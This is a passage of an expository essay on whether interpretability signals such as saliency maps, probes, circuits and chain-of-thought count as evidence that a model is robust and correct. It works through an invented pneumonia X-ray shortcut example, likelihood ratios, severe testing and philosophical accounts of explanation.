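# Interpretability Signals as Evidence of Model Robustness and Correctness

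## Correctness, robustness and the signals said to reveal them

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Its developers choose the examples, the general form of the function and the procedure that adjusts its numbers, of which there may be billions, but they do not write the rule that the finished model applies. Interpretability is the study of that rule. An interpretability signal is any measurement or description meant to show how a model reaches its outputs, such as a heat map over an image, a reading of a network's internal activity, or the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers want such signals for many purposes, including to support the belief that a model gives right answers and will keep giving them when conditions change.

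### Two classifiers with one test score

It may seem odd to want more than a good test score for that belief. An invented case shows why people do.

A team trains classifiers to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a chest clinic and a general hospital. At the clinic, 90 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and the X-ray machine prints a small marker in the corner of every image. At the general hospital, 10 per cent have pneumonia, and the images have no marker. The team holds back 1,000 images for testing, 500 from each site. One classifier, the lung model, uses the appearance of the lungs and correctly classifies 90 per cent of the sick patients and 90 per cent of the healthy ones. Another, the marker model, predicts pneumonia only when the marker is present. It correctly classifies 450 images from each site, so its accuracy is also 90 per cent.

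The team then tests both models at a third hospital, which prints no markers and where 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. If the lung model works as before, it detects 180 of the 200 cases, while the marker model detects none. The marker model is still right 80 per cent of the time, because it classifies every patient as healthy and 800 of them are. Zhou (2023), in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, describes a very similar case in which the marker is a cancer centre's timestamp, and real examples also exist.

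On the original test images the two models at least make different mistakes, which a careful reader of the results might notice. But suppose that every clinic patient is ill, every general-hospital patient is well, and the lung model is good enough to get them all right. Then the models agree on every image, and no amount of testing on images from those two hospitals will separate them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make the general point: behind the same outputs there can be very different computations, and one of them may rest on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data without being what makes it right. ("The same outputs" has to mean the same on the inputs tried. Two models that agreed on every possible input would also fail together.)

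In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random draws. The retrained models had similar held-out scores but behaved differently on specially designed stress tests, so which model a team gets from such a pipeline is partly luck. A shortcut that improves the held-out score is a different problem. If the marker carries information that the lung does not, the best-scoring model has to use it, and every retrained copy will share the fault.

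Once somebody suspects the marker, behavioural tests will expose it. The team can score subgroups separately and find that the marker model misses all 50 sick patients at the general hospital. It can also test the model at the third hospital, or paint the marker out of an image and see whether the answer changes. D'Amour and colleagues call these stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests. Zhou observes that the difficulty lies with weaknesses nobody has thought to test for. Interpretability signals are most obviously useful for finding those weaknesses.

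### Correct about what?

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines a model's correctness as the extent to which it computes a desired function, so claims of correctness can vary widely in strength.

The weakest sense of correctness applies to a single output, as when a model labels an X-ray as pneumonia and the patient has pneumonia. The marker model is correct in this sense for 450 sick people at the clinic, but for a reason unrelated to their lungs.

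Average correctness concerns a population. Write $P$ for the source of the cases, $X$ for an input, $Y$ for its true answer and $f$ for the model, and let the loss $\ell$ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected risk

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

is then the model's error rate on $P$. A test on held-out data estimates this number. With 1,000 random images and 90 per cent right, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, which is good enough for most purposes, but the estimate holds for $P$ and for nothing else. It also says little about any small group inside $P$, such as those 50 patients.

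The strongest claim is that the model is right on every input in some set $S$, so that a single counterexample refutes it. If $S$ is small, a computer can try every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) bounds the performance of a small network over all $64^4$ of its valid inputs, about 16.8 million. If $S$ is unbounded, only a proof can establish the claim. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a training run that produced a component for answering questions about chains of statements. When the component was left to run until it settled, it was right on all 3,000 random contexts tested. In use, however, the language model reads off the answer sooner, and at that point the component was already wrong on chains of four statements. A formal check rejected it for this reason. More samples of the same kind would not have revealed the error,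 because the test let the component run longer than it does in use.

### Robust to what?

Robustness is staying correct when inputs change in ways that should not matter. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the word means little unless one specifies what should stay stable, what varies, how far it may vary, and how much instability is tolerable. For the X-ray models, one might require that accuracy fall by no more than two points when the images come from any hospital in the country.

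Stability alone is not enough. A classifier that calls every patient healthy is perfectly stable, but it misses every sick patient. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) refers to output that remains "stable or correct" under change, but a model can have one of these properties without the other.

Random noise is the mildest kind of change. Add a random disturbance $\delta$ to each input, such as the grain of a cheap sensor, and measure the average error, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X+\delta),Y)]$. Adversarial change replaces the average with the worst case. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) models it by taking the maximum error over a fixed set $\Delta$ of permitted disturbances,

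$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ might contain stickers on a stop sign or changes to pixels that no human eye can detect. The gap between these measures can be enormous. If one permitted disturbance in a million flips the answer on some image, a thousand random draws will almost certainly miss it, and an attacker who searches for it may well not.

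A population shift changes where inputs come from without altering the individual inputs. The relevant error is then $R_{P'}(f)$, where $P'$ is the new source, such as the third hospital. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that shifts can arise naturally, from attack, or from people's rational response to the model, as when borrowers learn what a credit model rewards.

Language models can also be tested with rewording that preserves meaning. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) does this by scrambling letters, dropping words, swapping in synonyms, and having a second model paraphrase the text. Dropping words may not belong in this group, since a missing "not" changes the right answer.

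A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. The marker model probably withstands noise better than the lung model, because a printed marker stays legible under grain that would hide a faint shadow on the lung, so a noise test would probably favor the wrong model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that training against tiny worst-case disturbances protects only against those disturbances, and that natural images vary in ways no small bound on pixel changes can capture. Even success on a new population is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can succeed there by accident. The marker model would do so at any hospital that also marked the films of its sickest patients.

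There is also a limit to how much robustness one can coherently demand, as Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. Suppose that one can morph any realistic X-ray into any other through a series of realistic X-rays, and that whenever a model says "pneumonia" it must also say so for every image within some fixed small distance. If each step in the series is shorter than that distance, each image must get the same answer as the one before, so "pneumonia" carries over even to an image that the model was supposed to call healthy. A model that meets the requirement everywhere therefore gives the same verdict on every image. Hornischer finds margins that vary with the input too weak, but thinks probabilistic versions of the requirement are more promising. A useful classifier must have a boundary somewhere, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify the inputs for which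 it holds.

### Families of signal

Attributions are the most familiar family of interpretability signals. An attribution method takes a model, one input and one possible answer, and scores each part of the input. The simplest method, occlusion, covers a part and records how far the model's confidence falls. Suppose the marker model gives a clinic image a pneumonia score of 0.95. Blacking out the marker lowers the score to 0.10, while blacking out either lung lowers it only to 0.94. The attributions are then 0.85 for the marker and 0.01 for each lung, and drawn over the image as colours they form a saliency map. Gradient methods instead measure how fast the score changes as a pixel changes, LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input, and SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over the possible sets of other features. All these methods show which parts of the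 input mattered, each under a different definition of mattering, but they don't show what the network did with those parts.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numerical values its internal units take on as it processes an input. The team could record the activations for a few thousand X-rays, label each X-ray with its hospital, and train a probe to predict the hospital from the activations alone. High accuracy would show that the information is present at that point in the network, but not that the diagnosis depends on it. The lung model might well carry the same information without using it.

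Probes test only for concepts that researchers choose in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders learn features from the model's activations. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. The result is a list of numbers showing how active each feature is, and feature 2,113 might be strongly active on a particular image. If that feature is active on images with print in the corner, a person or another model may label it "printed marker", but the label is an interpretation added afterwards. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour, or may be illusory.

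A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. For example, a language model may complete "Anna and Ben were in the kitchen, and Ben handed a cup to" with "Anna". To find the circuit for this ability, researchers assemble many such sentences and disable parts of the network, separately or in groups, to see which ablations worsen the answers. The result is a diagram of the parts that seem to matter, which counts as a success if those parts alone recover the model's performance on the examples. This evidence is causal because the researchers intervene on the model instead of only observing it. But as Barez and colleagues stress, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing that one has identified the mechanism precisely, and a circuit may capture only some of the computation.

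Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. In a short decision tree, for example, a reader can follow a patient's temperature and symptoms down the branches to the prediction, and that path is the model's computation. Readability depends more on a model's size than on its type, however. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a simple linear formula can mislead, because the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age.

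Finally, language models can write out chains of reasoning, such as the intermediate steps of a word problem, before giving an answer. These steps can affect the answer, because the model produces each new word from the text so far, including its own. But the steps are also output, and even fluent ones may not match the computation that produced the answer. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* remarks that humans, likewise, may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

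### Method, explanation, metric, conclusion

The claim that "the saliency map shows the model is sound" involves four separate things. The method is a procedure, such as occlusion with black patches of a certain size. The explanation is the procedure's output for a particular model and image. The metric is a number that grades the explanation. The conclusion is what a person then believes about the model.

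A worked example keeps them apart. One popular metric is comprehensiveness, which Zhou sets out as follows. Rank the $L$ parts of an input $x$ by their attributions, remove them one after another from the top, and average the fall in the model's score:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\big],$$

where $f$ now stands for the model's score for the answer and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ is the input without its top $l$ parts. Treat the clinic image as three parts, the marker and two lungs. Occlusion ranks the marker first. Removing it takes the marker model's score from 0.95 to 0.10; suppose that removing one lung as well gives 0.08, and removing everything 0.05. The falls are 0, 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90, and $\kappa$ is about 0.66. A rival explanation that ranks the lungs first might produce scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.05, for a $\kappa$ of about 0.23.

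The metric correctly gives the higher score to the map that points at the marker, because that map is closer to what the model computes, even though the model is bad. The rival map would look more reassuring to a doctor, but it is wrong about this classifier. A high score for an explanation therefore does not measure the quality of the model, though the vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the two. Zhou, for one, uses "correctness" for whether an explanation reflects the model's internal logic, which most of the literature calls faithfulness, while the same word applied to a model means that its answers are right.

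People have to draw the conclusions from these signals, and some conclusions need much more evidence than others. The team can reasonably infer from the occlusion map that the marker drove the model's answer on this image. They would need many more images to show that the marker drives its answers in general. To conclude that the model will fail at the third hospital, they also need to know that the hospital prints no markers. The lung model calls for an even larger inference, because people who see a map highlighting the lung may be tempted to conclude that nothing else is wrong. Zhou found that saliency methods can miss cues that a model certainly uses, and advises against certifying a model on the grounds that it "passes" this sort of inspection. Someone also has to interpret the highlighted pixels in medical terms. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026)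 points out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which she cannot learn from a list of active pixels.

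## When a signal counts as evidence, and how much

A doctor who sees a saliency map centred on the lung will probably trust the classifier a little more. Whether she should depends on how often a classifier that relies on a hidden shortcut would produce an equally good map, which she cannot tell from the map itself. Her map is a good reason for trust if such classifiers rarely produce one like it, and almost no reason if they nearly always do.

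### The likelihood ratio

Call a model robust if it meets some stated requirement, such as losing no more than two points of accuracy at any hospital in the country, and brittle if it does not. The likelihood ratio of a signal $s$ is

$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{P(s\mid\text{robust})}{P(s\mid\text{brittle})},$$

the share of robust models that show the signal divided by the share of brittle models that show it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, becomes a single multiplication if one writes beliefs as odds:

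$$\frac{P(\text{robust}\mid s)}{P(\text{brittle}\mid s)}=\Lambda(s)\times\frac{P(\text{robust})}{P(\text{brittle})}.$$

A signal is evidence for robustness if its ratio is above 1 and evidence against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the signal doesn't change how likely the model is to be robust.

Suppose an auditor has 200 classifiers, 100 robust and 100 brittle, and does not know which are which. (The numbers are invented.) She runs the same explanation method on each and looks for signs that the model relies on anything except the lungs. The explanation is clean, meaning it shows no such signs, for 90 of the robust models and 70 of the brittle ones. She then picks a model at random, so her prior probability that it is robust is 50 per cent. If its explanation is clean, the model is one of 160, of which 90 are robust, and the probability rises to about 56 per cent.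 If its explanation does show such signs, the model is one of 40, of which 10 are robust, and the probability falls to 25 per cent.

The ratio for a clean explanation is 90/70, or about 1.29. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) reprints a widely used scale for such ratios, also called Bayes factors. On that scale, 1 to 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 10 to 30 is strong, and only values above 100 are extreme. Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, is a critic of the scale, but it gives a rough sense of how weak 1.29 is. The calculation doesn't include how sharp the maps look, and the maps for the 70 brittle models may look just as good as those for the 90 robust ones.

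Some signals in actual use have a ratio that may be close to 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration of 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responses" to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. One of the paper's own experiments uses BERT, an older language model. Probes trained on each of its layers could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones far better than guessing would. The researchers then gave the network random weights, 100 times over, and trained the same kind of probe on each scrambled copy. No layer of the real network did significantly better than the copies. The words of a review evidently carry enough information about its verdict that a probe can recover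 much of it even after a network that has learned nothing has processed them. (The gap did widen towards the later layers, so a larger experiment might find a difference there. For parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the copies.)

Scrambled copies are an easy comparison, though, because they don't resemble brittle classifiers, which are trained and do well on familiar images but fail elsewhere. A signal that never appears in scrambled copies could still be equally common in models that use the lung and models that use the marker, in which case its likelihood ratio for robustness would be 1.

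### Finding a fault and finding none

The clean result moved the auditor's belief by six points and the fault moved it by 25. This follows from a kind of bookkeeping. Before she looks, she expects a clean explanation with probability 0.8 and a fault with probability 0.2, and her possible later beliefs, weighted by these chances, have to average out to her present one:

$$0.8\times 56.25\%+0.2\times 25\%=50\%.$$

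Before a reviewer checks a model's explanation, the changes she expects in her belief that the model is robust, weighted by the probability of each result, must cancel out. Otherwise, she could predict which way her belief would move, and she should already have moved it. The rarer result must therefore shift her belief further. Most explanations look clean, including most explanations of brittle models, so a fault is usually rarer and more informative.

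A clean explanation may mean that the model has no fault, that the fault appears only on other images, or that the method cannot display it. A visible fault is less ambiguous. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) lists "No evidence of risk is not evidence of no risk" among the stock warnings of statistics. On the Bayesian account this is slightly too strong, because a search that finds no fault is some evidence that there is none, and it counts for more if the search was likely to find one. The auditor's method exposes only 30 of the 100 brittle models. If it exposed 95 of them and still cleared 90 robust ones, a clean result would raise her belief that the model is robust to about 95 per cent.

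The asymmetry depends on fault reports being rare, and too many false alarms reverse it. Suppose another method reports a fault in 60 of the robust models and 80 of the brittle ones. A fault report now lowers belief that a model is robust only to 43 per cent (60 out of 140), while a clean result raises it to 67 per cent (40 out of 60).

It also fails when the model encodes the "fault" but does not use it, as the lung model might with the hospital's identity. Counting a probe's success in reading that information as a fault gives a signal with a ratio of about 1, even if the probe is perfectly accurate. If painting out the marker changes the diagnosis, however, the model was using it, and the fault counts as evidence again.

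### Methods that agree

A second clean explanation adds no evidence if the method that produced it always gives the same verdict as the first. Suppose an auditor runs such a method on a model that has already passed the first. All 160 models that passed before pass again, and 90 of them are robust, so her belief that the model is robust should stay at 56 per cent. Multiplying by 90/70 again would wrongly give odds of about 1.65 and a belief of 62 per cent.

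The correct rule for two signals is

$$\Lambda(s_1,s_2)=\Lambda(s_1)\times\frac{P(s_2\mid s_1,\text{robust})}{P(s_2\mid s_1,\text{brittle})}.$$

The added factor compares how often $s_2$ appears among robust and brittle models that have already shown $s_1$. If the second method always agrees with the first, both probabilities are 1, and so is the factor. Multiplying the methods' separate factors is valid only if their errors are independent within the robust group and within the brittle group. If an auditor multiplied the factors for ten clean results from ten versions of effectively one method, her estimate of the probability that the model is robust would rise from 50 per cent to above 92, even though she would have learned no more than from one result.

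Dependence between methods can also work in her favour. Suppose she chooses a second method because it catches shortcuts that occlusion misses. It finds a fault in 35 of the 70 brittle models that occlusion cleared, and in none of the 90 robust ones. Of the 125 models that pass both checks, 90 are robust, so her belief that such a model is robust is 72 per cent, well above what independent methods would have given her. An auditor should therefore choose methods that miss different faults, rather than simply use more methods.

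Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems*, base a standard for explanations on a related idea from the biologist Richard Levins, that the "truth is the intersection of independent lies". They require different methods with the same goal to give consistent explanations of the same model or prediction. Because methods can agree for bad reasons, they also require the methods to give different explanations where the models or predictions differ. Each method must also pass a similar test on its own, by explaining similar cases similarly and distinct cases differently. Two methods that always highlight the middle of the image would agree with each other, but both would fail because they don't distinguish between different cases.

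These criteria bear on whether an explanation is correct, not whether the model is robust. Schuster and Boge also acknowledge that the studies they cite show only that violating the criteria damages trust. Nobody has established how closely meeting the criteria correlates with having a correct explanation.

### What direct tests leave over

Suppose the team has already run the marker model on a large sample of patients at the third hospital, where it detected no pneumonia at all. Somebody now offers a saliency map. For the question of whether the model finds pneumonia at that hospital, the map has stopped mattering. Philosophers say that the test result screens off the explanation, meaning that

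$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{test},s)=P(\text{robust}\mid\text{test}),$$

with "robust" standing here for good performance at that one hospital. The map may still help the team to find the cause and repair it.

Tests rarely screen off an explanation completely, but after good tests an explanation may change an auditor's confidence only slightly, even if its likelihood ratio is unchanged. If tests have made her 99 per cent confident in the model, a clean explanation raises that to 99.2 per cent, and one that shows a fault lowers it only to 97 per cent.

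Physicists often train a fast model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the results of a slow simulation, and direct tests are almost enough to evaluate it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, argue that a surrogate may remain largely a black box, provided that its predictions match the simulation's. Physicists can check it in various limiting regimes to learn where it works and where it fails. They still need to connect it with known physics, but the original simulation supplies most of that connection. They can also check the surrogate's predictions against the simulation for almost any input.

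A hospital cannot test a model on patients who have not yet arrived. Grote (2023) finds that claims about the performance of medical machine learning models transfer to new settings far less easily than claims about drug effects from randomised trials. Schuster and Boge mention the view that extensive testing can "partly screen off" the need to understand a system, but object that it is unclear when the tests are sufficient and varied enough. Explanations therefore have most to add in cases that tests do not cover: future patients, very rare conditions, attacks that nobody has tried yet, and cases where nobody can establish the right answer.

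Unfortunately, the likelihood ratio is also hardest to know in these cases. Before anyone can say that 90 per cent of robust models and 70 per cent of brittle ones get clean explanations, someone must sort a collection of models into robust and brittle, presumably by testing them. The best available approach seems to be to measure the rates on models that researchers can test and assume that they carry over to a model that researchers can't test. Some researchers now take such measurements when they predict behaviour on unseen inputs from a model's internals. The assumption gets weaker the less the new model resembles the tested ones.

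### Severe tests

Mayo asks how well a claim has been tested, rather than how probable it has become. Her severity requirement, which develops an idea of Karl Popper's, is that the data must agree with the claim and that, with high probability, the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. She uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for what a procedure provides when it was practically guaranteed to find agreement.

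One of her examples is itself a predictive model. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins of Duke University claimed they could predict which chemotherapy would help which cancer patient, and more than 100 people signed up for trials that ran from 2007 to 2010. According to a student who raised the alarm, when the team checked the model on held-back data, it had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best, so the model could hardly fail the check. Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, repeated the work with the test data kept properly apart and found that the predictions were no better than chance.

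The auditor's method is better than that, but it would find a fault in a brittle model only 30 per cent of the time, so the claim "this model is robust" had a 70 per cent chance of passing even if it was false. Someone who judges evidence by the severity of the test would call this a poor test, and a Bayesian would raise the probability that the model is robust only from 50 to 56 per cent. In practice, both would treat the pass as weak evidence.

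*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on Mayo's blog, describes an inference in the opposite direction, from performance to mechanism. Because image-recognition networks are about as accurate as people, many researchers suppose that the networks work as human vision does. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argued in 2023 that the evidence for this is remarkably weak. We would also expect similar accuracy from a good network that recognised objects quite differently.

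The Bayesian and severity accounts also agree about very strong signals, provided the two hypotheses being compared are fixed in advance and each gives the signal a definite probability. If the likelihood ratio is $c$, then $P(s\mid\text{brittle})=P(s\mid\text{robust})/c$, which cannot exceed $1/c$. A signal with a ratio of 20 therefore appears in at most one brittle model in 20, so if a model were brittle, a claim of robustness that required the signal would usually have failed. Mayo accepts such a bound but stresses that its conditions are narrow.

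Prior beliefs are one reason a claim's probability can differ from how well it has been tested. If 95 per cent of a supplier's models are robust, a clean explanation from the auditor's method raises the probability that a given model is robust to 96 per cent. That claim is very probable but still badly tested. Mayo points out that physicists thought the Higgs particle probable well before they could regard its existence as well tested, in about 2012. A claim can also pass a severe test and remain improbable. Suppose that only 20 of 2,000 models are robust, and that a far better method clears 90 per cent of robust models and just 5 per cent of brittle ones. It clears 18 robust models and 99 brittle ones. Each of the 117 has passed a severe test, but a buyer who takes one of them has only a 15 per cent chance of getting a robust model. The buyer therefore needs to know the base rate as well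 as the severity of the test.

Selective reporting causes more trouble in practice. Mayo describes a researcher who finds no benefit in a drug trial and then searches the data until some subgroup appears to have done better. People who explain models can similarly choose the method, the layer, the images and even the colour scale. Suppose an analyst tries three independent methods, each with the auditor's rates, and shows her client only a clean result. The evidence is then that at least one of three methods came out clean, which happens for 99.9 per cent of robust models and 97.3 per cent of brittle ones, a ratio of about 1.03. A Bayesian who knows about the search can use that ratio, but one who treats the clean result as the only one tried will use 1.29.

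Mayo's complaint also covers hypotheses drawn from the data. An analyst might look through a thousand maps, notice that many highlights fall low on the left side, and conclude that the model has learned to look for fluid there. The maps are very probable under this hypothesis because the analyst made it to fit them. A test that compares only likelihoods will give it the same support as a prediction made beforehand. Bayesians can answer that such hypotheses deserve a low prior. Mayo thinks the problem is instead that the procedure could not have uncovered a mistake, which would be true even if the hypothesis were quite believable. Mayo seems right about how people ought to report explanations, because a reader needs to know how many places the analyst looked and how often the same search would suggest a pattern in a network that had learned none.

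Finally, a likelihood ratio can mislead if its two hypotheses leave out other possibilities. Mayo takes an example from a paper by van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend Bayes factors. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the ratio in favour of "90 per cent of swans are white" over that hypothesis is infinite. But the same swan does little to rule out the possibility that 30 or 60 per cent of swans are white.

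The same thing can happen with X-rays. If a map centred on the lungs appears for 90 per cent of models that use the lungs and 1 per cent of models that use the marker, the ratio is 90, "very strong" on the usual scale. But some models may rely on the exposure settings of the clinic's machine, which change the brightness of the whole lung area, and 90 per cent of these models may also produce maps centred on the lungs. If half of brittle models do this and the other half use the marker, then 45.5 per cent of brittle models produce the reassuring map, and the ratio drops to about 2. The denominator $P(s\mid\text{brittle})$ is an average over every way of being brittle, including ways nobody has thought of, and its weights are usually guesses.

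Van Dongen and colleagues have tried to account for severity in Bayesian terms, by requiring both a high Bayes factor and a low probability of misleading evidence if the competing hypothesis is true. Mayo objects that "the competitor is true" is a narrower condition than "the claim is false". The exposure settings illustrate the difference, since they could make the claim false without making the competitor true. She adds that, on van Dongen and colleagues' own view, only the Bayes factor counts once the data are in.

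### Evidence and proof

Suppose an auditor applies a method that never errs to 300 random X-rays from one hospital and finds that the model relied on the lungs every time. If the model relied on something else in 1 per cent of such images, she would still get this result about one time in 20, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. She can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. At just under that rate, a model that reads 100,000 images a year could be relying on something else in nearly 1,000 of them. Her sample also provides no evidence about images from other hospitals, or about images that an attacker picks because they are unusual.

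Explanations of a model's behavior on some inputs support a claim about all inputs only with a further premise, most naturally that the model performs the same computation on every input. Much of the appeal of circuits is that understanding this computation once would then mean understanding it everywhere. Yet even an explanation that fits every input can be incomplete, as a small network in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An analyst who switches off B finds that A alone produces the right output for both inputs, and reports A as the circuit. But if B is instead forced to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input, while the reported circuit still predicts a copy of the input. In a larger network, an unusual input might similarly switch on a part that the explanation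 omits.

No finite likelihood ratio can make an uncertain belief certain. Certainty requires $P(s\mid\text{brittle})$ to be exactly zero, so that no model that breaks the requirement could have produced the signal. A valid proof that a model meets the requirement has this property, and for some small networks researchers can turn an explanation into such a proof. The proof covers only the model and requirement it describes, so a hospital would still have to check that both match the ones it uses.

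A single wrong answer disproves the claim that a model is right on every input, but a strange explanation does not, because the model could reach the right answer in an odd way every time.

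## Accounts of explanation, and whether reliability requires one

Saliency maps, probes and circuits are all called explanations, though they have little in common. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1940s about what an explanation is, and an interpretability signal must meet a different standard under each account. They also disagree about whether anyone needs an explanation of a model to judge it reliable. A model is reliable, roughly, if it gives right answers most of the time in the conditions where people will use it.

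### What would explain a diagnosis?

On Carl Hempel's account, explaining something means deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. In the stock example, which Schuster and Boge repeat, a flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry entail the length of its shadow. The marker model labelled a clinic X-ray as pneumonia because of the marker in its corner. The statements "this model answers pneumonia whenever there is a marker" and "this image has a marker" likewise entail that answer. An interpretability signal would have to supply the general statement, and it would be evidence that the output was to be expected.

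That standard is easy to meet. Erasmus and colleagues, whom Schuster and Boge discuss, hold that every deep network already meets it, since the network's configuration and the input together entail the output. Schuster and Boge doubt that a configuration is anything like a law. Even if it were, the derivation would exist for both the lung model and the marker model, so it would give no reason to prefer either.

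Critics of Hempel also noticed that a derivation can run in the opposite direction from an explanation. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the sun's angle entail the flagpole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, recovering the hospital's identity from a lung model's activations with a probe does not show that the hospital's identity explains the model's diagnosis. Hempel's account also needs a way to tell laws from regularities that merely happen to hold, and shortcuts raise the same problem. Pneumonia clouds the lung at every hospital, whereas marked X-ray films are associated with pneumonia only because of which patients visit one clinic. Deriving the model's answer supports trusting it at a new hospital only if whatever makes the answer right at the old hospital also holds at the new one.

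James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), replaced derivation with intervention. Roughly, one thing explains an outcome if changing it, and nothing else that could affect the outcome, would change the outcome. Occlusion comes close to this. Blacking out the marker made the pneumonia score fall sharply, but a black patch is also an unfamiliar object, and perhaps any black patch in a corner would have had the same effect. The team can check by covering an empty corner instead. If the score stays high, hiding the marker probably caused the drop. Schuster and Boge caution that the perturbations behind SHAP do not generally establish causes for the user, though they can suggest possible causes to test by experiment.

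A signal that meets Woodward's standard is evidence about which changes would alter the model's output, and his account is the closest of the four to the idea of robustness. But that evidence covers only the kinds of change that somebody tried. The signal also identifies causes of the model's answer, which may be unrelated to the causes or effects of pneumonia.

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver required more of an explanation. It must describe the parts that produce a phenomenon, what each part does, and how their organisation leads from one step to the next. A circuit might meet this standard, though a map of the pixels that mattered would not. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the explanations that mechanistic interpretability offers as causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, among other things. Such a circuit would be evidence of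 how the network gets from input to output. But mechanisms can produce wrong answers as regularly as right ones, and an analyst could accurately describe a circuit that detects the marker. To argue from a circuit to reliability, the analyst has to show that the computation suits the task and that the network still performs it on unfamiliar inputs.

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which always involves a contrast. "Why pneumonia?" can mean "why pneumonia rather than healthy?" or "why pneumonia rather than tuberculosis?" A model might use the marker to separate the sick from the well, and the lungs to decide which disease the sick have. A map of why it chose pneumonia rather than tuberculosis would accurately highlight the lungs. A doctor who thought the map showed why the model chose pneumonia rather than healthy would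 trust the model for a bad reason. On van Fraassen's account, a signal is evidence only about the contrast it addresses, so anyone who offers one ought to state the contrast. Schuster and Boge accept that context matters in this way and conclude that different methods suit different explanatory problems.

### Lovely and likely

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the loveliest explanation of some evidence, which would give the most understanding if it were true, from the likeliest, which is most likely to be true. These can be different explanations. "Opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but explains next to nothing. A good conspiracy theory accounts for every detail, but it is almost certainly false.

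Adding detail to an explanation can make it more satisfying, but it can never make it more probable. In the earlier example, a language model completes "Anna and Ben were in the kitchen, and Ben handed a cup to" with "Anna". An analyst proposes that one set of components detects that "Ben" occurs twice, another suppresses the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name. Each step has a clear function, and together they would explain why the model also handles names that were rare in its training data. But if each step has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole explanation has a 51 per cent chance. The less detailed claim that the answer depends somehow on which name is repeated follows from this explanation, so it is at least as probable.

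Now suppose that the missing name came first in all the analyst's sentences. A model that repeated the first name would have done equally well on them. She can separate the two explanations by starting the sentence with "Ben and Anna" instead. Her explanation still predicts "Anna", and the rival predicts "Ben". If the model answers "Anna" in 95 of 100 such sentences, the rival is wrong, but her explanation isn't quite right either. The best explanation is now messier. The repeated name usually decides the answer, but something else, perhaps a weak bias towards the first name, occasionally overrides it. Anyone who cares about reliability needs to know about the other five sentences, which her original explanation doesn't cover.

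Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness and are often right to. It is not obvious whether this works for networks. *Evaluating Explanations* ties good explanation to compression, the ability to capture many observations in a short account, and adds that networks develop structures that compress information as they learn to generalise. If so, a short account of such a network may have a fair chance of being true. But its companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), stresses that training grows a network rather than building it, so no designer had a reason to make the parts easy to describe. A lovely explanation is a good source of predictions, but it is weak evidence until somebody has tested them.

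### Explanations that are partly false

A complete account of a large network would be too long for anyone to read, so people have to simplify. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a false simplification can still give real understanding. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. No gas is like that, but the law still shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another, because the size and attraction of the molecules make little difference in ordinary conditions.

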